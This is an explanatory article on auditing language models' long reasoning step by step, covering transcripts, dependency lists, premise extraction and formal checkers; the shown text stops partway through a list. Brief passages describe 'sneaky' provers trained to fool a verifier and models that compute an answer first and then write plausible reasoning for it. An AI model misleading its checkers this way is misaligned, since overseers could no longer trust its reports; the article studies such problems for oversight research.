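# Verifiable reasoning transcripts: auditing a model's long computations step by step

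## What a transcript records and why checking single steps can be enough

A verifiable reasoning transcript is a record of a long computation. It lists the result of each step and the earlier results that step used, so a person or program too weak to repeat the whole computation can still check it one step at a time. The idea comes from theoretical computer science. AI safety researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

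Models take on work that nobody has time to read closely, so people need a way to check it without reading all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be one that careful human judgement would accept. But paying experts to read an entire contract to produce one training example would be far too expensive.

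Computer scientists describe this situation with two roles. The *prover* claims a result and has plenty of computing power, but nobody has a reason to trust it. The *verifier* has little time or skill and must accept or reject the claim. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a human. A smaller program can also be the verifier. A protocol between the two is useful if the verifier accepts true claims and, with high probability, rejects false ones.

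Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model takes this text as input as it continues, so it can still use a figure from line three when it writes line thirty. A chain of thought looks much like a transcript, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a step.

### The definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the transcript for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. If it runs for T steps on an input x, its *transcript* is the string y = (y_1, y_2, …, y_T), where y_t is the symbol (in the paper, a bit) that the machine writes at step t. By convention, the last entry, y_T, is the output.

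The machine computes y_t by reading certain entries of the transcript, and I(t) is the set of their positions, formally called the relevant coordinates. A plainer term is *dependencies*, which can conveniently also include any part of the input that the step reads. For an ordinary Turing machine, the size of I(t) stays below a fixed limit however long the computation runs. Step 1,000,000 reads only a handful of symbols, just as step 10 does, so checking it takes no more work. Computability textbooks use a related object, the computation history, which stores the machine's entire state at every step. A transcript is smaller because it records only what the machine wrote, and I(t) gives the positions of the other entries each step needs.

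Some steps cannot be worked out by rule from the entries above them, such as judging whether a contract clause is ambiguous or reporting what a search engine returned this morning. The formal model handles these steps with an *oracle*, a source that the machine can query and that answers in a single step without showing how it reached the answer. For language models, the 2023 paper uses the oracle to represent human judgement and other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor observations and the outputs of other software. An oracle step can have more dependencies than an ordinary one, up to the full length of the question. For example, someone who rules on a page-long clause has to read the whole page.

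Oracles can also be inconsistent. Two lawyers may disagree about the clause, and one lawyer may read it differently on different days. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) therefore restates the definition so that the dependencies determine the probability of each value of y_t, and the actual value is drawn using fresh randomness.

A step is *locally valid* if its entry is correct given its dependencies, even if those dependencies are wrong. A *step checker* determines whether a single step is locally valid. It may be a program, a proof assistant (software that checks formal mathematical proofs), another model or a person.

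### A clinic's bill

In a small example, a clinic treats 240 patients with a drug. Every patient gets one dose, 15% need a second, and each dose costs $30. A grant pays $5,000 towards the bill if its wording covers every dose on the bill, including second doses. How much does the clinic itself have to pay?

| Step | Entry | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 patients need a second dose | Inputs: 240 patients, 15% |
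| 2 | The clinic gives 276 doses | Input: 240 patients. Step 1 |
| 3 | The doses cost $8,280 | Input: $30 a dose. Step 2 |
| 4 | The grant's wording covers second doses | Input: the text of the grant. Oracle: a reader's judgement |
| 5 | The clinic pays $3,280 | Input: $5,000. Steps 3 and 4 |

A pocket calculator can check steps 1, 2 and 3, and also step 5 once step 4 has settled whether to subtract the grant. Step 4 is a query to the oracle, since somebody has to read the wording and decide. If the answer were no, the clinic would pay the full $8,280.

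Suppose step 2 mistakenly gives 286 instead of 276. Step 3 multiplies 286 by $30 and gets $8,580, and step 5 subtracts the grant and gets $3,580. Both figures are wrong, but both steps are locally valid, because 286 doses do cost $8,580 and subtracting the grant from that does leave $3,580. Only step 2 fails a local check, because 240 plus 36 is not 286. Step 4 doesn't depend on the number of doses, so the error doesn't affect it.

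The wrong results in steps 3 and 5 are *inherited errors*. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls them accumulation errors and distinguishes them from native errors, which arise within the step itself. It notes that earlier work on checking mathematical solutions made little use of this distinction beyond discarding everything after the first mistake. The distinction helps when someone has to repair the record. A grader who compares each entry with the true figure finds faults in steps 2, 3 and 5, while one who checks each step against its dependencies finds only the fault in step 2. The list of dependencies then shows that steps 3 and 5 need recalculating, and nobody has to consult the grant's wording again.

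### Why a wrong output implies a faulty step

If a transcript's output is wrong, at least one of its steps is not locally valid, as with the clinic's slip.

To see why, we can compare the transcript with the true one, which a faultless run would have produced. The two differ in the last entry, so there is a first step, t, at which they differ. Every entry before t matches the true transcript, so step t had correct dependencies. A correct step would have produced the true entry from them, so step t is not locally valid. It follows that a transcript in which every step is locally valid has a correct output.

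The argument depends on several conditions that ordinary prose often breaks. First, each step may read only the input and earlier entries. If two claims cite each other, each can be correct given the other even though both are false. Second, the transcript must contain every result that a later step uses. If a text jumps from "36 second doses" to "the clinic pays $3,280", checking that last step means doing the whole calculation. Third, each entry must have a definite correct value. If an oracle can answer the same question differently each time, there is no such value, and the argument has to use probabilities instead.

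"Wrong" here means wrong for this input and these instructions. If 20% of the patients turn out to need a second dose, the true cost to the clinic is $3,640, but all five steps in the table remain valid. Checking the steps cannot catch a false input. It also cannot catch a bad answer from an oracle, because the formal model defines correctness by the oracle's answers.

Checking every step of a calculation takes about as much work as doing it, but the checking can be divided. Different checkers can take different steps at the same time, and none of them has to understand the whole calculation. The verifier gains more when rejecting a record, because a single invalid step is enough to show that the record does not support its output. If someone else can find that step, the verifier only has to check that one. The debate protocols of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rely on this.

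A correct output does not show that every step was valid. Suppose the clinic's transcript has 286 in step 2 and then, by a second mistake, $8,280 in step 3. Both steps would fail a check, yet the final figure is right. Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, on school science, arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's quality threshold. That threshold is not the same as local validity, and much larger models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to infer valid steps from a correct answer.

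Knowing that most steps are right doesn't help much either. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, human graders marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three 2025 models and found 58% of the steps correct. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. Even if each of 20 steps independently had a 95% chance of being valid, the whole transcript would be free of faults only about 36% of the time.

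### Two ways to read a model's text as a transcript

Unlike a Turing machine's computation, a language model's text doesn't come divided into well-defined steps. Anyone who wants to check it step by step must first specify which machine the text is a transcript of. There are two candidates, and they lead to quite different checks.

One candidate is the neural network itself. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) describes how it runs. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The system draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so the text serves as the machine's memory. If the network is the machine, each token is one entry in the transcript and depends on all the preceding text, including the prompt, whereas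 the Turing machine's I(t) was small and fixed.

A verifier can then check a token by running a trusted copy of the network on the same preceding text and comparing the results. The results may differ even when the prover is honest, because computers round off when they add. The order of additions therefore affects the result slightly, and that order varies with the hardware and with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through the same model with deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different outputs. When prover and verifier share the seed of the random number generator, however, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Checking is also faster than generating, often by a factor of three to five, because the text already exists and the network can process all of it in one pass. But the verifier still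 needs the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the hardware to run them, so the method is more useful to a verifier who distrusts the prover than to one who lacks computing power.

The other candidate for the machine is a set of ordinary-language instructions that the model is supposed to carry out, which is the reading in the 2023 paper. In its example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students writes a plan to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. The model follows this plan, which serves as the machine, and lists what a reader would need to check that it did so, such as the passage from each study that justifies including it.

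Under this reading, a step is a claim ("this study has a clear methodological flaw") that depends on a few premises. Checking it means judging whether the claim follows from those premises. This doesn't require access to the network, so it would work equally well on text written by a person.

The 2023 paper formally defines the transcript as the string of tokens that the model outputs, but nobody can judge a single token, so somebody must divide the text into claims and identify the premises of each. Researchers have since devised special formats for this job. The argument must also be complete. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the 2023 approach would require a model that writes software to document completely how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.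 They regard this as a significant sacrifice. According to the 2023 paper, its results apply only where a model can produce reasoning that careful human analysis could have judged correct.

In special cases the two readings coincide. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that makes one openly available model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, correctly execute all 1,857 rules of a very simple general-purpose computer. Nearly every rule maps two symbols to one new symbol. The text the network produces is also a run of that computer, which anyone can check against the table of rules. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes mathematical proofs built on the same idea, in which the tokens of a transformer (the standard design of language models) encode the history of a Turing machine step by step. These results establish that a model's text can be a transcript in the strict sense,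 but ordinary chains of thought come with no such guarantee.

In the ordinary case, the same line can pass on one reading and fail on the other. Suppose a model working on the clinic's bill mistakenly wrote 286 in step 2. The step fails on the instructions reading but passes on the network reading, since a trusted copy of the model, given the same text and seed, would almost certainly write 286 too. If an employee then quietly corrects the error and the two figures that depend on it, every claim in the record follows from its premises, though rerunning the network exposes the edit.

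### Three questions about any transcript

Since the checks can disagree, anyone who relies on a transcript has to be clear about what they want to know. There are three things to ask:

1. Does each step follow from what it cites?
2. Did the claimed model produce this text?
3. Does the text contain the reasoning that led to the answer?

If a clinic manager only needs to know what to pay, it is enough that every step follows. The proof above doesn't depend on who wrote the transcript or why. If the inputs are true and the judgement about the grant is sound, five valid steps establish the figure of $3,280, even if the transcript came from an unknown model or a rival's accountant.

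The source of a text matters to a customer who may not be getting the model they pay for, and to an investigator who has to establish what a system did. Karvonen and colleagues report, for example, that when the developer of the Kimi K2 model compared outside companies' versions of it with a reference version, some reached only 61–72% similarity in how the model used software tools. Recomputing tokens addresses the question of where a text came from, but it does not show whether the text's claims are true.

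Neither kind of check shows whether the written steps produced the answer. A network does a lot of arithmetic between tokens that it never writes down. A model might compute $3,280 before it writes step 1 and then produce five correct steps that end there. Each step would follow, and a rerun would confirm that the model wrote them. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that written reasoning does not always reflect the computation behind an answer, and that researchers can sometimes read the answer off a model's internal state before the reasoning begins. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a long enough chain of dependent operations has to pass through the written text, which would limit how much a model can compute without writing it down.

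The difference is clearest in step 4. Training might leave a model with a tendency to favour whichever answer lowers the bill, and the model might then write a respectable argument from the grant's wording. If the argument is good, the clinic can rely on it. But someone who plans to let the same model read a thousand other grants unsupervised has learned very little about how it will read them.

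## Recording the steps and what each one depends on

The method used to divide a model's prose into steps and list what each step depends on affects how many mistakes a checker finds later.

### How much to put in one step

*AutoData* (2026), a project that selects training text for language models, counts each move from premises to a conclusion as one step, so an argument with two deductions in a row has two steps. Descriptions and recalled facts don't count as steps. For example, "the clinic treats 240 patients" is an input, and "36 patients need a second dose" is a step.

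A record can also use larger steps. For example, it could combine the first three lines of the clinic's bill into "The doses cost $8,280." But if that figure is wrong, the record doesn't show whether the mistake was in the number of patients, the number of doses or the price. Very small steps add more places to make a mistake, because each one needs its own list of dependencies. A sensible size is probably the largest step that the intended checker can judge reliably in one go.

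Models that reason at length correct themselves along the way. Suppose a model writes "286 doses" and three lines later "wait, 240 plus 36 is 276". A checker who rejects any record with a faulty step would throw out a sound calculation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes treating such reasoning as a graph in which the model can add, change or delete entries as it goes. But deletion loses history that an investigator may want, so it would be safer to keep both the wrong entry and its correction, and have later steps cite the correction. The output then no longer depends on 286, so someone checking only the output can skip that entry.

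### Who lists the dependencies

The reasoning model can list its dependencies as it writes, or a second model can add them afterwards. If the reasoning model lists them, the list is part of its claim, and a checker can catch wrong citations. A second model can annotate any text, including existing text, but has to infer what the reasoning model relied on. It may supply premises that would have made a step valid instead of the ones the reasoning model used.

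Researchers try to prevent this through their instructions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Pro as an outside annotator and forbids it to invent steps or intermediate facts. The prompt in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) tells the annotator to include implicit dependencies as well as explicit ones, and to keep dependencies even if the reasoning is wrong. One of the prompt's worked examples is a solution that wrongly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), which multiplies out to x² − 2x − 15. The solution then gives the zeroes as −3 and 5 and their sum as 2, both of which follow from the bad factoring. The expected answer links each line to the one before it, so a reader can trace the error forward to the sum.

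Another example in the same prompt shows how debatable such lists can be. The question is how many vertical asymptotes y = x/(x² + 1) has. One line of the solution is "We must solve x² + 1 = 0", and the next is the claim that x² + 1 is positive for every real x. The expected answer makes the second line depend on the first, but x² + 1 is positive whether or not anyone needs to solve the equation. The first line explains why the writer mentioned this fact, but a step checker needs its justification.

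With a fixed format, a program can catch some bad dependency lists. In *DAG-Math* (2025), the annotator fills in a form in which every dependency must exist and come before the step that cites it. This rules out circular arguments but doesn't show that the annotator picked the right steps.

Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same problem. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model solve each problem five times and turn each solution into a graph, with a confidence score for every link between steps. They keep the links that have enough support across the five graphs and have a model write a new solution that follows them. This tends to remove mistakes that appear in only one attempt, but a mistake that most attempts share can survive. The new solution may be a better argument, but it is not a record of any of the five original computations.

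### Missing and superfluous dependencies

Suppose step 2 of the clinic's bill, "the clinic gives 276 doses", cites the 240 patients but not step 1, which gives the 36 second doses. A strict checker has to reject the step, although it is correct. A lenient one may guess where the other 36 came from and approve a step that the record doesn't support. The omission also makes repairs unreliable, because if somebody later corrects step 1, nothing in the record shows that step 2 needs recalculating. Some systems try to fill such gaps. *VeriCoT* (2025), for example, prompts a model to look for missing premises in the source material or in common sense.

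An unnecessary dependency does less harm, because a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows when someone adds a third. But it can cause false alarms. If step 4, the reading of the grant, wrongly cited step 2, an error in the number of doses would make someone recheck the grant's wording unnecessarily. Irrelevant premises can also distract a language model that is checking the step.

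### Natural Program: the model cites its own premises

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much this distraction matters. They designed a format called Natural Program, in which the reasoning model cites premises as it writes. It keeps ordinary language because, in their view, program code cannot express many kinds of reasoning, such as moral reasoning or claims about what is likely. The model starts by numbering the facts in the question. Each step then gets the next number and a bracket with the smallest set of earlier lines that it uses. In this format the clinic's bill looks like this:

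```
#1. The clinic treats 240 patients, and each gets one dose.
#2. 15% of the patients need a second dose.
#3. Each dose costs $30.
#4. A grant pays $5,000 if its wording covers every dose on the bill.
#5. [The text of the grant]
#6. How much does the clinic itself have to pay?
#7. (by #1 #2) 36 patients need a second dose.
#8. (by #1 #7) The clinic gives 276 doses.
#9. (by #3 #8) The doses cost $8,280.
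#10. (by #5) The grant's wording covers second doses.
#11. (by #4 #6 #9 #10) Final Step: The clinic pays $3,280.
```

A verifier needs only lines 1, 7 and 8 to check line 8. Checking line 10 still takes judgement, but the bracket shows what the person judging it has to read. A step may use common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days, without citing it, but the verifier should object if the step uses 29 instead.

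The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on six sets of problems, each with 50 valid examples and 50 with mistakes. When the model judged a whole chain of thought at once, it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. It approved almost every chain and caught only 7% of the faulty ones. With Natural Program, the model checked each step against only the premises that step cited. It was then right 69% of the time and caught 54% of the faulty examples. When it checked step by step but saw all the earlier lines, its accuracy was 57%, so leaving out irrelevant text made a large difference. With the short premise lists but no worked example of a check in the prompt, accuracy fell to 53%.

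The format did not improve results on one task, in which the model joins the last letters of a series of words. Each step in that task builds on all the previous ones, so there is little irrelevant text to remove.

Ling and colleagues also describe a step that their checker rejected because of a missing dependency. In the problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the line with the difference, not the one with the March figure. Rejections like this help explain why discarding solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. An auditor who has to rely on the citations would still want the step rejected, even though a user who only wants the answer would be worse off.

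Citing the right line doesn't help if the model misreads it. In a problem about how many penny coins a girl has, the model converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies, and the checker did not flag the error.

### Premise-augmented reasoning chains: another model adds the premises

Natural Program only works if the reasoning model follows the format. Mukherjee and colleagues take an ordinary chain of thought and have a model add each step's premises afterwards. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC).

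The premises P_i of a step s_i are a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions. *Verifiability* means that a checker can tell from P_i alone whether s_i is correct. *Minimality* means that this stops being possible if any one premise is missing. If F(s | P) is 1 when P is enough to verify s and 0 otherwise, the conditions are:

F(s_i | P_i) = 1, and F(s_i | P_i without p) = 0 for every p in P_i.

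An incorrect step can have premises under this definition, since 240 and 36 are enough to show that 286 is wrong. A step can also have more than one minimal set of premises. A checker can verify the clinic's $8,280 from the 276 doses in step 2, or from the 36 second doses in step 1 together with the inputs. A list can therefore satisfy both conditions even if the writer used a different set.

The paper compares two ways of finding premises. In the *aggregative* method, a model receives the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the *dyadic* method, the model checks each pair of steps in a separate query, so a 20-step solution takes 190 queries instead of about 20.

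The dyadic method's extra work did not give better results overall. *Precision* is the share of the premises a model names that are in the reference list, and *recall* is the share of the reference list that the model names. On school mathematics problems with correct answers, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% with the aggregative method to 99% with the dyadic one, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. When models looked at one pair at a time, they often named indirect dependencies. In the clinic's bill, an example would be citing step 1 for the total cost, which only needs the number of doses from step 2.

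Once the premises are available, the procedure for finding errors has three stages:

1. A model extracts the premises of every step.
2. A model checks each step for mathematical mistakes on its own, and for logical consistency against its premises. A step that fails either check has a native error.
3. The procedure follows the links between steps and marks an inherited error wherever a step passed its own checks but has an incorrect premise.

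With the clinic's slip of 286 doses, the second stage should flag step 2, and the third stage steps 3 and 5.

To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated the solutions. The researchers sampled 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones, and used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 71 items and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The scores therefore measure agreement with o1-preview's labels, which seem to have been fairly good but imperfect.

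The table gives the aggregative method's precision and recall, then each model's accuracy at labelling steps when given the full text and when given the premises it had extracted. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Premises, GSM8K (precision / recall) | Premises, MATH (precision / recall) | Error labels, GSM8K (full text / premises) | Error labels, MATH (full text / premises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
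| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 89 | 51 / 82 | 59 / 65 | 60 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 71 / 82 | 70 / 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 / 64 | 56 / 60 | 55 / 70 | 56 / 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 / 95 | 73 / 89 | 64 / 79 | 65 / 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 / 86 | 58 / 69 | 67 / 72 | 63 / 69 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 94 | 69 / 90 | 69 / 80 | 67 / 76 |

Recall is the more important measure because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check. The larger models found roughly 90% or more of the reference premises, and their lists seem to have been good enough for the next stage, labelling errors. Three of the stronger models found premises more easily than they judged steps. When the researchers replaced the extracted premises with the reference ones, these models got at most about 3.5 points better at labelling errors, and sometimes slightly worse.

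The paper reports an overall gain of 6 to 16 percentage points in finding errors, but individual results vary more. Qwen 2.5 72B, which isn't in the table, gained 17 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on MATH.

The biggest improvement was in identifying inherited errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of inherited errors from the full text and 58% with premises, while its rate for native errors rose from 61% to 75%. Some of this difference arises because the model had to decide for itself whether an error was inherited when it was given the full text, whereas the PARC method works that out from the links. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of showing the model less text, although the Natural Program experiment suggests that this benefit is real.

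Using premises also made models more likely to reject good steps. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 65%. GPT-4o had no such problem on GSM8K, but on MATH its accuracy for correct solutions fell from 99% to 92%. These false alarms add to the cost of paying an expert to review each flagged step.

Tests with planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. When GPT-4o used premises to check GSM8K solutions, it correctly labelled 87% of the steps in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions where Llama had made its own mistakes.

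All the models in these tests date from 2024. More recent projects find premises with newer models, which may well do better. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5. The PERL results are more useful as evidence that premise lists help than as a guide to current error rates.

### Training models to write checkable steps

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that is easier to check, instead of adding structure afterwards. OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 on school mathematics, using a method they called prover-verifier games. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained provers in two roles, a "helpful" one that wrote correct solutions the verifier would accept and a "sneaky" one that wrote wrong solutions to fool it. They found that training for correct answers alone could make solutions harder to check. The game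 improved what the researchers called the legibility of the helpful prover's solutions, which people could check more easily under time pressure.

Those solutions were still free text. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write a small program in the form of a graph. Each entry is either a number or one of six arithmetic operations, with a list of the entries it uses. The clinic's number of doses would be:

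```
{"id": "doses", "type": "op", "op": "add",
 "inputs": ["patients", "second_doses"]}
```

A computer runs the graph to get the answer, so an operation can't have a missing input or an addition error. But the format has no way to record a judgement. Somebody would have to settle the question about the grant beforehand and enter $5,000 or zero as a plain number, which would hide the most debatable step in the bill.

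The model first learns by imitating example graphs. For the arithmetic tasks, GPT-4o writes these graphs, and the researchers keep those that produce the right answer and end in an operation. Without that last rule, a graph could just state the answer and leave its other entries unused. The model then trains with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It writes 16 solutions to a problem, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A valid graph adds 2 points to the score, and an invalid one subtracts 2. An exactly right answer adds 3 points, and a near miss adds 1 or half a point. Each value the graph shares with the reference graph adds another point. In proof tasks, the score depends on how closely the facts and links match those of a reference proof.

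The researchers tested four small models, with two to four billion parameters, on five tasks. GSM8k+ consists of school word problems with new meanings for plus, minus, times and divide, so a memorised answer is wrong. iGSM contains automatically generated word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. In Entailment and ProofWriter, the model builds a proof from given facts. The table shows average percentage scores for models that write graphs after both training stages, models that write free text after reinforcement learning, and models that only imitated free-text solutions.

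| Task | Graphs | Free text, reinforcement learning | Free text, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 35 | 8 | 24 |
| iGSM | 59 | 32 | 49 |
| MATH | 19 | 61 | 40 |
| Entailment | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| ProofWriter | 61 | 10 | 48 |

Graphs performed better than free text on four tasks. But in the two proof tasks, a solution counts only if its facts and steps exactly match the reference proof. Reinforcement learning rewarded that match for graphs but rewarded only the right answer and format for free text, so the comparison favours graphs.

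On MATH, graphs did far worse. Even models trained to answer without reasoning scored 26%. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that free-text models benefit from having seen many of these problems before, and their tests found signs of this. The format may also be part of the reason, since much competition mathematics doesn't reduce to six arithmetic operations. They acknowledge that the method only suits tasks with a natural graph structure.

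The records are usually shorter than free text. On iGSM, Qwen3 4B, the largest of the four models, wrote 233 tokens on average, compared with 1,423 for free text after reinforcement learning. Some records were longer, such as Gemma 2 2B's on GSM8k+, which took 324 tokens, compared with 216 for free text.

A graph can run without errors and still be wrong. On GSM8k+, between 72% and 87% of failures came from a wrong operation or formula. A graph that multiplies the number of patients by $30 but leaves out the second doses will still run. Someone has to compare the operations with the problem, though the graph makes them easy to find. Even when the graph is correct, the model's stated answer may not come from it. The researchers also tested this by asking for an answer alongside the graph.

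*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a format for logical arguments that relies on Lean, a proof assistant with its own formal language. The model receives a set of premises and a statement, both translated into Lean, and has to decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. It writes a separate section on each possibility. If it claims that the premises prove or disprove the statement, it must supply a Lean proof.

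Lean proofs routinely list what each step depends on. In one example, the problem is to determine whether a man called Elian has bad taste. The proof has to show that he is experienced, and the line that does this cites three premises: he appreciates culture, people who appreciate culture travel, and people who travel become experienced. Lean would reject the line if it left out any of them.

VeriLogic also uses GRPO, but it scores the parts of a response separately. The whole response earns credit for a correct final answer and valid format. Each section earns further credit for a correct verdict and for agreeing with the rest of the response, and the two sections with proofs earn more if Lean accepts them. Credit for a section affects only that section's text, so the model can earn credit for a good disproof even if it then chooses the wrong answer. When the system is in use, the model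 can make up to three attempts to repair a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

On 1,700 questions from six logic benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.5% for Qwen3 8B, from 76.7% to 90.4% for Qwen3 4B, and from 56.5% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The starting figures are for untrained models that already had the questions in Lean form.

Tests of the separate parts on Qwen3 8B suggest that most of the accuracy gain came from the formal language and the chance to fix rejected proofs. Translating the questions into Lean raised accuracy from 80.7% to 90.0% without any training. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 92.7%, but GRPO with random rewards reached 91.9%. Scoring the sections separately gave 93.7%, and adding repairs brought it to 96.5%. Without repairs, the training falls short of LogicReward, an earlier method that reached 94.7% on the same model.

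The model has to write three sections for every question, a formal proof whenever it claims that the premises settle the question, and sometimes several repairs. Chen and colleagues give no token counts, so it is hard to say how much text this adds.

The test questions were also unusually suitable, because the researchers kept only those that had a working Lean translation and, for true and false statements, a proof that Lean accepted. A contract or a medical report would come with neither. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises mean the same as the original text.

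## Checking one step

How much we can trust a passed check depends on the checker. A proof assistant leaves almost no doubt about a narrow formal claim, while a model or a person can judge nearly any claim but makes mistakes.

### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean are the strictest step checkers. A Lean proof applies a small set of logical rules many times, and a small core program called the kernel checks each application. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, the definitions it uses and Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. A careful reader also uses Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, in case the author added one.

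As with VeriLogic's premises, the formal theorem may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who translates a theorem without allowing for this may state a different claim, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Assumptions can also contradict each other by accident, and because any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, a valid proof from them is worthless.

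OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them, and many come with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can know that the formal theorem holds without following the argument. But somebody still has to read that theorem, with every definition it uses, and compare it with the manuscript's claim. The formal version might cover only a special case, or a mistake in one definition might make a hard theorem easy.

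OpenAI warned that the results without formal versions could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). These results need a much closer reading. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can leave the rest locally valid but unsound, with no visible sign of the problem.

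### Logic solvers

Most reasoning is first written in ordinary prose, so *VeriCoT* has a model translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. A program called Z3 then checks whether the step follows from what is already established in the record.

In one example, a document states that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The reasoning is that Charlie, who lives with his parent, was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023. The next step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, so Charlie does. Z3 can't get from a birth year to an age on its own, so a model supplies the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The rule about children of 18 or younger isn't in the document either, but it follows from the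 rule about children under 21.

A step can follow from the established statements, contradict them, or do neither. If it does neither, a model looks for further premises in the question, the source document or common sense. The system discards any premises that contradict the established statements and runs Z3 again. A step fails if it contradicts the established statements, if the new premises still aren't enough, or if the model can't translate it.

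The researchers tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Solutions that passed | Passed without added premises | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45 | 3 | 94 | 76 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25 | 3 | 84 | 81 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15 | 1 | 87 | 80 |

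An answer is more likely to be right when its reasoning passes, though only slightly on the biomedical questions. A failure is much less informative. On the tax questions, 80% of the answers were right, but only 13% were both right and backed by reasoning that passed.

The third column shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves out. Hardly any solution passed until a model added the missing premises, so a pass means that the steps follow if the reader accepts those premises. A model that reviewed them found 84–93% of the common-sense ones acceptable and 87–96% of the others properly grounded in the source. That leaves a fair number of bad premises, and Z3 does not check whether a premise is true. The translation into logic can also be wrong.

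When a solution failed, the researchers showed the model what had gone wrong and asked for a revision. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45% to 60%, but the share of right answers fell from 76% to 74%. On the other two tasks, accuracy rose by less than two points. The revisions may have repaired the reasoning behind answers that were already right, or just made it easier to translate. Either way, a rising pass rate is weak evidence that a model's answers are improving.

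In the clinic's bill, Z3 could confirm that the grant applies if it covers "every dose given" and a second dose is a dose given, but it couldn't check whether the people who drafted the grant meant the phrase to include second doses.

### VeryTrace: a program with model audits

A contract or a plan usually mixes calculations with judgements. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, turn such reasoning into a structured record in which a program checks whatever it can run and a model audits the rest. The record keeps a running list of variables, such as the number of doses or a robot's position, and has four types of step:

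- **ASSUME** brings in a premise from the problem.
- **COMPUTE** gives a formula and the new value of a variable.
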